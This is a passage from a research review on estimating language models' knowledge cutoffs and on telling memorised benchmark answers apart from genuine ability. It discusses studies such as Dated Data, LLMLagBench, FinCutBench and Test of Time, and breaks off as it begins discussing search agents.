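Even if we know exactly when a model's training data ends, we know little about how old most of it is. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured this by testing how well models predict monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on the opening of every version. The month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

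For three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the best fit was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, the best fit was mid-2019, although its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data, much of which came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 2023 crawl can contain versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia copies in RedPajama's data came from before 2023.

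Developers try to remove repeated pages, but their software misses many near-duplicates, such as copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes wikipedia.org, yet a model trained only on it still fitted Wikipedia versions from around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied the articles.

Deliberate repetition has the opposite effect, moving the best fit to a later date. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version without the repeats, the best fit moved earlier.

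This kind of effective cutoff is useful for warning users that answers may be out of date, but it is the wrong limit for a post-cutoff benchmark. RedPajama fits 2019 best, yet it could have learned an early-2023 fact from the newer Wikipedia copy. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many commercial developers don't release. Marone told Ai2 (*Tracing knowledge cutoffs*, 2025) that the team had analysed some closed models in the same way but could not verify the results, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Ai2 is the non-profit laboratory behind Olmo, an open model that Cheng and colleagues tested.

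### Breaks in scores on dated news

A question-based test also works on closed models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from them, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered accurately before the news came out. One question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. A program then sorts the scores by date and looks for breaks, points where the average changes sharply.

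For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, this produced three different dates:

| Source of the date | Cutoff of GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer when asked | September 2021 |
| Break in its scores | September 2023 |
| Declared by OpenAI, according to Pęzik and colleagues | July 2024 |

The model's average score fell from 0.72 before the break to 0.19 after it. Some of the 0.19 may come from facts the model learned from the ten months between the break and the declared cutoff, and some from lucky guesses or mistakes by the scoring model.

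A model's own answer about its cutoff is the least useful of the three sources. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023 as its cutoff but correctly answered many questions about events up to late 2024. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), a study of coding agents, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 when asked repeatedly.

Scores often fall well before a model's stated cutoff because people keep writing about an event for years, and training data that ends soon after the event contains few pages about it. The online *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, maintained by Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, lists August 2025 as the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 1.50 on events from December 2024, 1.09 on January 2025, 0.62 on February and 0.21 on March. It scored close to zero from May onwards.

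Caution can also lower the scores, because models are instructed to write "I don't know" when they don't have the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of questions about events up to February 2023, 47% of those about events from then until December 2024, and 95% of those about later events. Its average score fell across the same three periods, from 1.25 to 0.93 to 0.05.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double breaks may reflect separate stages of training. That is possible, but about a dozen of their 35 models have a break in February 2023, including models from Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral. These developers probably did not all change their training data at the same point. A shared cause seems more likely, such as harder questions from that month on or a change in the web pages that they all collect.

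### FinCutBench: 45 months of financial facts

FinCutBench includes a check for changes in difficulty. It has 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in English about US markets and half in Chinese about Chinese markets. The questions are split equally among four subjects: the economy and policy, industries and supply chains, the path of the market, and the prices of individual assets. One question asks on which trading day in August 2024 the S&P 500 had its lowest close.

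A program writes 130 of each month's questions from price data and economic statistics. GPT-6.1 Sol writes the other 70 from research reports by securities firms. Three experts reviewed a sample of 126 of these, and at least two approved each one.

Li and colleagues assign each question to the month in which its answer became public. The model answers each question three times without documents or search, and has to choose an option each time. The researchers then test the monthly averages for a decline, fit a curve to them and run a resampling check.

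The decline test establishes whether there is a fall at all. It starts with the month of the model's release and the 12 months before it, and tries every way of dividing them into an earlier and a later part. The earlier part has to score above the 25% expected from guessing and also above the later part. For each comparison, the test calculates

p = exp(−2d²/R)

Here p is an upper limit on the probability that chance alone would produce a difference as large as d. For the comparison with guessing, R is 1 divided by the number of earlier questions. If a model scores 30% on 1,000 earlier questions, d is 0.05 and p is about 0.007. For the comparison between the two parts, R is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in each part. The test uses the larger of the two p-values.

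Trying many divisions raises the chance of a false alarm, so the test corrects for their number. If it detects no reliable decline, it is repeated with six earlier months added and a stricter threshold. The first threshold is 0.025 and the second is 0.0083. All the thresholds sum to at most 0.05, so the risk of detecting a decline that isn't there is at most 5% for each model.

The next step fits a curve with three phases: a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. If S is the last month of the high plateau and B the first month of the low one, accuracy in a month t between them is

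low + (high − low) × (B − t)/(B − S)

A program tries all permitted pairs of dates S and B, with each plateau lasting at least two months, and keeps the pair with the smallest squared errors. B is the measured boundary. Li and colleagues then repeat the fit with a low plateau of at least three months, and accept the result only if neither date moves by more than one month.

The resampling check shows how much the boundary depends on the particular questions used. It redraws the questions at random within each month and subject, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times.

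| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
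| Qwen3.5-122B | None found | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |

The boundary for GPT-6 Astra is June, two months after its stated cutoff. Accuracy is already at the low level that month, so May is the last month with higher accuracy, and the stated cutoff is about one month too early.

The change can be gradual. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025, three months before the stated cutoff, and reached the low level in June 2026, four months after the cutoff. The decline may have ended slightly later, because June was the latest boundary the procedure could have found. The data stopped with the model's release in July, and the low plateau had to last two months.

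Claude Haiku 4.5's boundary matches the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge, though the match is imprecise because the resampled boundaries span nine months. The model's accuracy dropped from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% on facts from February, although its training data continued for another five months.

Li and colleagues checked whether later months had harder questions by giving the same questions to four Qwen2.5 models that were too old to have learned the answers. From the first four months of Astra's test period to the last four, the old models' accuracy fell by 3.9 points and Astra's by 50.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by only 10.1 points, so harder questions could account for over a third of its drop.

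The boundary also depends on the subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's boundary was March 2026 for the path of the market, June for industries, and August for the economy and policy. The test found no decline for individual assets. A date measured on financial questions may therefore be wrong for a benchmark about films or elections.

### What a model still knows after the boundary

FinCutBench's low plateau, the level at which accuracy settles, may be above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose it is 31%, and the model guesses at random on every question it can't answer. It can then answer 8% of the questions and gets a quarter of the other 92% right by luck. On a benchmark with open answers, where guessing rarely works, that 8% could make up most of the closed-book score. The model may also be able to answer questions about a month's most famous events but almost nothing else from that month.

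The instructions can keep a test from detecting such knowledge. On the questions from January to September 2026, Astra scored 53.8% when it had to choose an option. When Li and colleagues allowed "I don't know" as an answer, Astra gave it 96.4% of the time, and its score fell to 3.5%. It was almost always right when it gave any other answer. If it guessed blindly in the first test whenever it lacked the answer, it had the answer to about 38% of the questions. A closed-book baseline that lets Astra decline would miss nearly all of this knowledge, which the model might still use once it has search results.

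However, correct answers after the boundary don't always come from memory. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies, and accepted answers within five cents or 10% of the true figure. Sol got 87% right for results published before its decline and 31% for those after its boundary. When it was given each company's earlier financial data and asked to forecast the same later results, it got 32% right. The 31% may therefore be mostly good estimates based on earlier quarters.

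### Separating recall from guesses

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gives a model only a date and asks it 20 times which way the market moved. It then calculates from the replies how readily the model recalls an outcome for each month, and defines the effective cutoff as the last month in which this measure is above 0.1. A model that guesses confidently about every month will seem to have no cutoff.

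Jia reports a cutoff only if the model gives the right direction more often than chance. Three small Llama models failed this check, giving the right direction for 43%, 48% and 50% of the months, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Without the check, the small models would have appeared to have memorized outcomes from after their training.

As a similar safeguard, FinCutBench requires earlier accuracy to exceed 25%. Its results showed no decline in accuracy for the small Qwen3.5-4B, even with data going back to January 2023. The model must have a cutoff, but its knowledge of finance may be too limited for the test to detect one.

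Of seven models with an official cutoff date from their developer, Jia measured an earlier cutoff for five, the same cutoff for one and a cutoff one month later for one. Jia's cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2024, is four months before the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge, while FinCutBench's estimate matches Anthropic's date exactly. The two results are compatible, because October 2024 falls well within FinCutBench's range of resampled boundaries. When Jia changed how much randomness the models used in their replies, one cutoff moved by four months.

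### GPT-4o and the Biden–Xi meeting

A stated cutoff that is too early is the more serious problem for post-cutoff questions, because the benchmark then includes facts the model could have learned. Paleka and colleagues give a possible example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added an instruction saying that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November, a meeting announced only a week beforehand.

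Paleka and colleagues caution that GPT-4o might have guessed the date, since newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit in October. But LLMLagBench also suggests that this version's knowledge goes past the cutoff OpenAI gives, 1 October 2023. The model's scores break four weeks later, on 29 October. It could have learned both facts in the MultiHop-RAG question about Nike and the Treasury yield by the measured date, but only one of them by the stated date.

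### Choosing a safe date

The safest simple rule is to use only facts that became public after the model's release, because a model cannot have learned from text written after its training ended. This is easy to guarantee for a downloadable model, since the weights in a downloaded copy don't change.

The rule can fail for models that run on a company's servers. The company may update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It may also add new facts to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt from Anthropic's Claude app that included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a fixed, dated version of the model and writing the system prompt themselves.

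Using only questions that date from after a model's release excludes many questions. Adding a buffer to the stated cutoff excludes fewer, and Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months. The next table shows how many FinCutBench questions each rule would leave for three models, counting only complete months up to September 2026.

| Use only facts from after | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
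|---|---|---|---|
| The stated cutoff | 1,000 | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| The stated cutoff plus 30 days | 800 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| The stated cutoff plus three months | 400 | 800 | 3,200 |
| The month of the measured boundary | 600 | 600 | 3,800 |
| The model's release | 0 | 400 | 2,200 |

A 30-day buffer would have been about right for Astra but too short for Sol, whose knowledge of facts from April and May was above its low level. Three months would probably have been enough for Sol. Even that would be too short to exclude everything in Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, which extends two months past the end of the buffer.

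Using fewer questions makes the result less precise. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points with 1,400 questions and 4.9 points with 400. Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so the release rule leaves no complete month of questions, and researchers would have to wait for October's.

Paleka and colleagues expect the choice to get harder. Developers are releasing models sooner after their cutoffs, so a buffer of a few months after the cutoff may extend to the release date anyway. They are also replacing models faster, which leaves less time to collect new facts before the next release. For the same reason, benchmarks that use a short recent period, such as LiveBrowseComp with its 90-day window, have to be rebuilt often.

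A study that compares several models also needs a rule that nobody can adjust after seeing the scores. Arjmandi recorded every model's cutoff on 24 June 2026, before the first scored run, and froze the list. The latest cutoff was 31 January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8. Adding 30 days gave 2 March, and 77 programming-contest problems published after that date qualified.

A program also checked before each phase that the company was serving the right model. The study included Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the similarly named Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a cutoff of March 2026, which is later than the earliest date permitted for problems. If one had been switched for the other unnoticed, some of the problems could have been in the model's training data.

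A frozen list's reliability depends on the accuracy of its dates. Arjmandi acknowledges that the list can't rule out exposure that developers haven't documented. A 30-day buffer would not have covered an error as large as Sol's.

Jia gives each model its own test period, starting after its measured cutoff, instead of setting one date for all models. In one test, models had to work out the dates of economic data from which the dates had been removed. When all models shared the same period, one model correctly identified 11 of 16 months that were supposedly after its cutoff. On the months after its own measured cutoff, it identified only 3 of 8. Separate periods keep more questions for older models and remove those that newer models may have seen answered in training, but the models then answer different questions, so their retrieval gains are no longer directly comparable.

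## Whether a fall in accuracy after the cutoff shows memorisation

To check for memorisation, researchers can test a model without documents and compare its accuracy on benchmark questions from before and after its cutoff. If the model does worse on the later questions, they usually conclude that it had learned some of the earlier answers in training.

### What the comparison assumes

A fall in accuracy after the cutoff shows memorisation only if the earlier and later questions differ in nothing but whether the model could have memorised them. Suppose memory adds 30 points to a model's accuracy on the earlier questions. If the later questions are also harder, and this lowers accuracy by another 10 points, the total fall is 40 points and memory looks more important than it is. If the later questions are easier, and this raises accuracy by 30 points, the two effects cancel and accuracy doesn't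 fall.

Questions from before and after the cutoff also need comparable wording. A model may complete a sentence that appeared many times in its training data but miss the same fact in an unfamiliar phrasing. If the earlier questions copy their sources word for word and the later ones don't, accuracy can fall even when the model has learned both sets of facts equally well.

The cutoff date also has to be right. Suppose the later questions cover 12 months, but the training data continues through the first three. Memory then helps on a quarter of the later questions, and the measured fall shrinks from 30 points to 22.5.

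These conditions are easy to break by accident. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand long online discussions. To check for memorisation, it compares older discussions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 2026 discussions from Hacker News, a technology forum. The models had no systematic advantage on the older discussions. But the two sites differ in subject and structure as well as in the dates of their discussions. If the Stack Exchange questions are harder, that could hide an advantage from memory.

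Grouping questions by difficulty helps, but it can leave very few in each group. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rediscover the findings of 30 published machine-learning studies. They rated each task as easy, medium or hard, then compared studies from before and after the cutoff within each level. Each group contained between one and eight tasks. An agent using GPT-5 scored lower on the later medium tasks than on the earlier ones (23.1 against 44.5), but higher on the later hard tasks (31.0 against 22.6). Wang and colleagues accept that this suggests there is no strong effect but doesn't prove it. With such small groups, even a fairly strong effect could go unnoticed.

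### Early before-and-after studies

Early versions of the comparison looked for leaked test material. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023; later published as *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*) used problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles. Both sites had released problems steadily for more than a decade, so there were many from before and after September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

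A lower score on newer problems could simply mean that the problems had become harder. The researchers therefore looked for a more specific sign. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, and fitted a regression of this form:

result ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

The multiplication lets the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence differ before and after the cutoff. If the models had memorised solutions, they should do better on problems with more copies online, but only on those from before the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues found this pattern for both models, and a general rise in difficulty would not easily produce it. However, newer problems had had less time to spread on GitHub, so a link between GitHub presence and accuracy would have been harder to detect among them.

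Li and Flanigan (2023) compared whole datasets in *Task Contamination*. They tested 12 models on 16 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The dataset predated the end of the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and came after it in the other 56. On the earlier datasets, the models were significantly more likely to beat a simple baseline that always gives the most common label.

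The newer datasets were apparently no harder. Models trained specifically for each task did about equally well on old and new ones, and the year of release explained only 0.1% of the variation in their scores. The pattern also held for models with different cutoffs, which suggests that it depended on a dataset's date relative to the model's cutoff. Between two successive versions of GPT-3, accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, whereas a general improvement in ability should have raised both.

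Li and Flanigan describe the method as having high recall but low precision. This means it will probably detect memorisation where it exists, but will also flag falls in accuracy that have other causes.

Wu and colleagues later made the same inference about facts. They attribute the lower scores on AntiLeakBench after most models' cutoffs to the loss of memorised answers. They also note that a program constructs all the questions in the same way. This keeps the wording constant, but the difficulty can still change because a later batch may concern more obscure people.

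Separating the two periods can change how models rank. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 forecasting questions and reports that accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher on questions whose outcomes were known before a model's cutoff. On a clean subset of 94 questions, Claude Opus dropped from second place to ninth, while the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this change is probably due to chance, because a score near 50% on 94 questions has a margin of error of about ten points.

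### *Test of Time*: one set of papers, two kinds of question

More recent evidence casts doubt on the high recall that Li and Flanigan described. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy may not fall after the cutoff even when the questions come from material that models have probably seen.

The study began with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that take more than five steps to solve. GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people checked the remaining 1,690, rejecting 47. The final 1,643 questions came from 1,098 papers and were spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

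The researchers gave the questions to eight models without web search. They also made fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 papers by removing five meaningful terms from each abstract, and tested three of the models on these. The table shows by how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed after its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics derivations | Mathematics derivations | Blanks in abstracts |
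|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 | – |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 | – |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 | – |

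On the derivations, accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The average change across all 16 was +2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all the models answered the same questions. A run of easier questions in 2025 would have raised many of the results together. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that the growing number of arXiv papers may include more trivial ones.

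All three models tested on blanks did slightly worse after their cutoffs. The 400 papers give 2,000 blanks, so the margin of error would be about 4.4 points even if the cutoff split them equally. The papers in RealMath, an earlier benchmark that had also shown no fall on model-written questions, provide stronger evidence. On blanks from those papers, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

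Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the language model that transformed the papers into questions. But the two formats also test different abilities. For a paper on the "symplectic Schur process", the derivation question asks for the limit of a determinant as a parameter grows. The fill-in-the-blank question asks for missing words, including the one before "Schur process". Remembering the abstract helps much more with the missing word than with the limit. (Even the missing word doesn't strictly require memory, because the full name appears two sentences later.)

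The wrong answers to the derivation questions support this reading, because none of the error categories is a forgotten fact. In a sample of 500, 51% misused a theory or formula, 42% misread the problem and 7% contained a calculation error.

### Rewording programming problems and news questions

Two further experiments come closer to isolating the effect of wording because they keep the underlying problem or fact the same. One used 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their cutoffs. o4-mini rewrote the problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the method of solution, so that a problem about matching parentheses, for example, became one about square brackets. The clear fall in accuracy disappeared on the rewritten problems. Leaked questions would explain this well, since a model that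 has memorised a solution may not produce it when the problem is reworded.

The other experiment is more relevant to closed-book baselines. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's dated list of current events, then had o4-mini reword them without changing the options or answers. The table shows the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in points.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Difference |
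|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | 2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | 2.60 |

Rewording moved all three results in the same direction, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy still fell by about two thirds as much as before. We would expect this if models retrieve a fact more easily when the wording is familiar but can still retrieve it when it isn't. The smaller results are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. If there were 1,000 questions on each side of the cutoff, chance alone could account for the original gaps of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

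### Tracing answers to training documents

The experiments so far can't confirm that a model saw a particular paper, because most developers don't publish their training data. For a final test, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public, and 40 arXiv papers known to be in that data. They wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one derivation question for each paper.

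They then used influence functions, which estimate how much more probable an answer would become if a given document had slightly more weight in training. The influence of a document z is approximately

−∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and L is the model's prediction error on the document. The gradient ∇ describes how a small change in each weight would affect a quantity. G approximates the curvature of the error, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when weight changes that improve predictions of the document also make the answer more probable.

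For each question, the researchers ranked documents from a random sample of 10,000 that included the 40 papers.

| Position of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential document | 31 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Among the top three | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The fill-in-the-blank questions are copied from the papers, so a close match would be likely even if the model couldn't supply the missing words. The derivation results are more informative. The source paper came first for seven of 40 questions, whereas by chance it would come first about once in 10,000. A question can therefore still be linked to a document in the training data even if its format shows no fall in accuracy after the cutoff.

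### What this means for factual baselines

Zhang and colleagues state that they do not take the absence of a fall to mean that there is no contamination. Their results are a reason to distrust that conclusion, especially for questions that require long reasoning, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a large fall on factual questions.

Accuracy on a closed-book question-answering baseline depends mostly on facts that a model can't derive, such as who won an election last month. It can collapse on questions about events after the training data ends, as Claude Opus 4.5's did on LLMLagBench's news questions. Wording effects of two to four points, like those in the Wikipedia experiment, are too small to explain such a drop.

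If a benchmark copies sentences from Wikipedia, the closed-book score may overstate how often the model would recall the same facts when users ask in their own words. Researchers can check this by rewording a sample of questions from before and after the cutoff and running the model again. If accuracy on the reworded questions also falls after the cutoff, that is better evidence that the model learned the facts, though the later questions could also be harder.

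### Subtracting the change in an older model

Harder questions should also lower the accuracy of a model that has learned none of the answers. Researchers can therefore give the same questions to an older model whose training data ends before both periods, and subtract its change in accuracy from the tested model's change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

In the invented example below, the earlier questions are about events from January to June 2025, and the later ones are about events from July to December. The tested model's training data ends on 30 June. The example also includes, for comparison, a newer model that has learned about both periods.

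| Model | Periods in its training data | Earlier questions | Later questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Neither | 20% | 14% | −6 |
| Tested model | Earlier only | 58% | 30% | −28 |
| Newer model | Both | 66% | 61% | −5 |

The tested model's accuracy fell by 28 points. The older model could not have learned either set of answers, so its 6-point fall suggests that the later questions were harder to guess or infer. Subtracting those 6 points leaves 22 points attributable to memory. Comparison with the newer model gives almost the same estimate, 23 points, and also shows that the later facts were not unusually difficult to learn.

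The 22 points give an estimate of k, the share of questions whose answers the model remembers. Without memory, the tested model would have scored about 36% on the earlier questions, which is the 30% it scored on the later ones plus the 6 points for difficulty. If it always answers remembered questions correctly, then 58 = 100k + 36(1 − k), and k is about 0.34. Researchers could put this value into the gain formula to estimate how much remembered answers reduce the benefit of retrieval.

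All of this assumes that a change in difficulty lowers both models' accuracy by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much weaker. Suppose that models are a third less likely to infer the answers to the later questions. A weak model's accuracy might fall from 6% to 4%, while that of a stronger model with no memory of the answers falls from 30% to 20%. Subtracting the weak model's 2-point fall from the stronger model's 10-point fall would leave 8 points that look like memorisation. On multiple-choice questions, greater difficulty would not lower the accuracy of a control model that is already guessing. The best control is therefore the most capable model whose training data predates the answers. A newer model whose training data covers both periods is a useful check.

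The estimate is also noisier than a simple comparison because it combines four scores. With 500 questions in each period and independent errors, the 22-point estimate in the example would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The margin would be smaller if the two models tended to miss the same questions.

A large enough effect survives these problems. In FinCutBench, subtracting the older Qwen models' fall from GPT-6 Astra's still leaves about 46 points.

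### ScholarCatalyst's cutoff check

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to check whether newer models had an unfair advantage in a search task. Their benchmark starts from 207 recent computer-science papers, whose lead authors described the question they had started with and marked which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, to answer it. A search system gets only the question and has to find those earlier papers in a collection of about 191,000.

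A model that had seen a finished paper in training might remember its reference list, so for the main results Kim and colleagues used models with cutoffs before any of the 207 papers came out. To see whether newer models benefited from memory, they selected 23 papers from February to December 2025 and 23 from May to August 2026, matching the two groups closely by subject.

The control was Gemini Embedding 2, a retriever that ranks documents by similarity in meaning. The search agents also used it as their search tool. The table shows recall on the paper's main questions, where recall is the average share of the marked papers that appeared in a system's top 20 results. An agent's lead is its recall minus the retriever's.

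| System | Cutoff | Recall, 2025 papers | Recall, 2026 papers | Lead, 2025 | Lead, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | – | 0.35 | 0.41 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
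| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the papers from after its cutoff, but so did the retriever, because the 2026 group was easier. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have been misleading. Sol's lead over the retriever was almost the same in both groups, so Kim and colleagues conclude that Sol shows no gain from having seen the earlier papers.

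The check could only have detected a large gain. Each group has 23 main questions, and questions in the full benchmark have about three marked papers each. Finding one more paper for a question with three would raise a group's average recall by about 0.014, more than the change in Sol's lead.

The older models show how much the results can vary without memorisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have seen either group, yet its lead fell by 0.05, the largest fall of any model. With the older models as controls instead of the retriever, Sol's apparent advantage on the 2025 papers is 0.02 relative to GPT-4.1 but −0.04 relative to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

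The method can't test Claude Fable 5.1 for memorisation. Its cutoff falls within the period of the 2026 group, so its training data may include some of the papers that were supposed to be new to it. Its leads are identical to Sol's, but they don't compare a period before its cutoff with one entirely after it. A proper test would need papers from after June 2026.

Kim and colleagues also tested memory directly. They gave each model a finished paper's title and abstract, without any search tool, and asked it to name up to 30 earlier papers. For the 2025 group, recall ranged from 0.14 for GPT-4.1 to 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1. They point out that a more capable model may remember more reference lists or may be better at working out which papers are relevant, and that the results fit both explanations equally well. Sol's results favour the second explanation, because its recall rose from 0.40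 for the 2025 group to 0.48 for the 2026 group, which it could not have seen. GPT-4.1's recall fell from 0.14 to 0.12.

### Telling leaked questions from known facts

A fall that remains after all these checks may mean that the model learned the facts, or that it saw the test questions themselves. To tell these apart, researchers can write new questions that closely match the originals and ask about equally old facts. The model has had the same chance to learn both sets of facts, but only the original questions could have leaked.

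Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for part of TruthfulQA, the benchmark about common misconceptions. They call the new set a retro-holdout, because a holdout is a set of questions that developers keep hidden during training, and this one was written years after the original. No language model helped to write it. They accepted the new set only after four tests had failed to distinguish it from the original:

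- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
- People who saw two original questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly less than the one in three expected by chance.
- A comparison of the questions' similarity in meaning found no significant difference.

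Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Knowing the truth about common misconceptions can't explain this gap, because it should help equally on both sets. Exposure to the original questions is a better explanation, but it is uncertain whether the two sets are equally difficult, because the margin of error on the difference was more than seven points for two of the three older models.

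Matched questions can also leak into training data. Parts of the new set went online on 1 January 2024, so Haimes and colleagues vouch for it only for testing models whose training data ends before that date.

The same idea can separate the effect of leaked questions on a closed-book score from the effect of knowing the facts. Suppose a model scores 70% on an existing benchmark, 58% on matched new questions about facts from the same period, and 20% on similar questions about facts from after its cutoff. The 12-point difference between the first two scores is the effect of leaked questions. The 38-point difference between the second and third combines knowledge of the facts with any change in difficulty. If an older model that knows neither period scores 5 points lower on the later facts, about 33 points are left for knowledge. This last step requires a model too old to have learned any of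 the answers, so it can't be used for long-established facts like those in TruthfulQA.

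## Whether search agents find answers or confirm remembered ones

A closed-book score measures what a model can answer without searching, but not how it uses that knowledge during a search. An agent may guess the answer from the first clue and run one search to check it. Supporters of new questions think a success like this distorts the measurement, because the agent had the answer before it searched. Supporters of existing questions can reply that knowing what to look for is part of searching well.

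### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Much of the evidence comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find, because the writers started from an answer and described it only through a combination of obscure clues. One question asks for a "learning institution" from clues that include its three-day event in 2002 and its graduation ceremony in 2003. Agents have become very good at such questions. The best score on Steel's leaderboard in October 2026 was 92.2%, from four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel.

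Tests on the live web are hard to repeat because pages and search rankings change. Chen, Ma and colleagues therefore built *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, the documents that support the answer and those that contain it are labeled. The collection also includes "hard negatives", documents that look relevant but don't help. Researchers can remove documents and see how an agent's answers change.

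### Three tests of how agents use memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) argues that agents often use search to confirm what they already suspect. It calls this "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and supports the argument with three tests.

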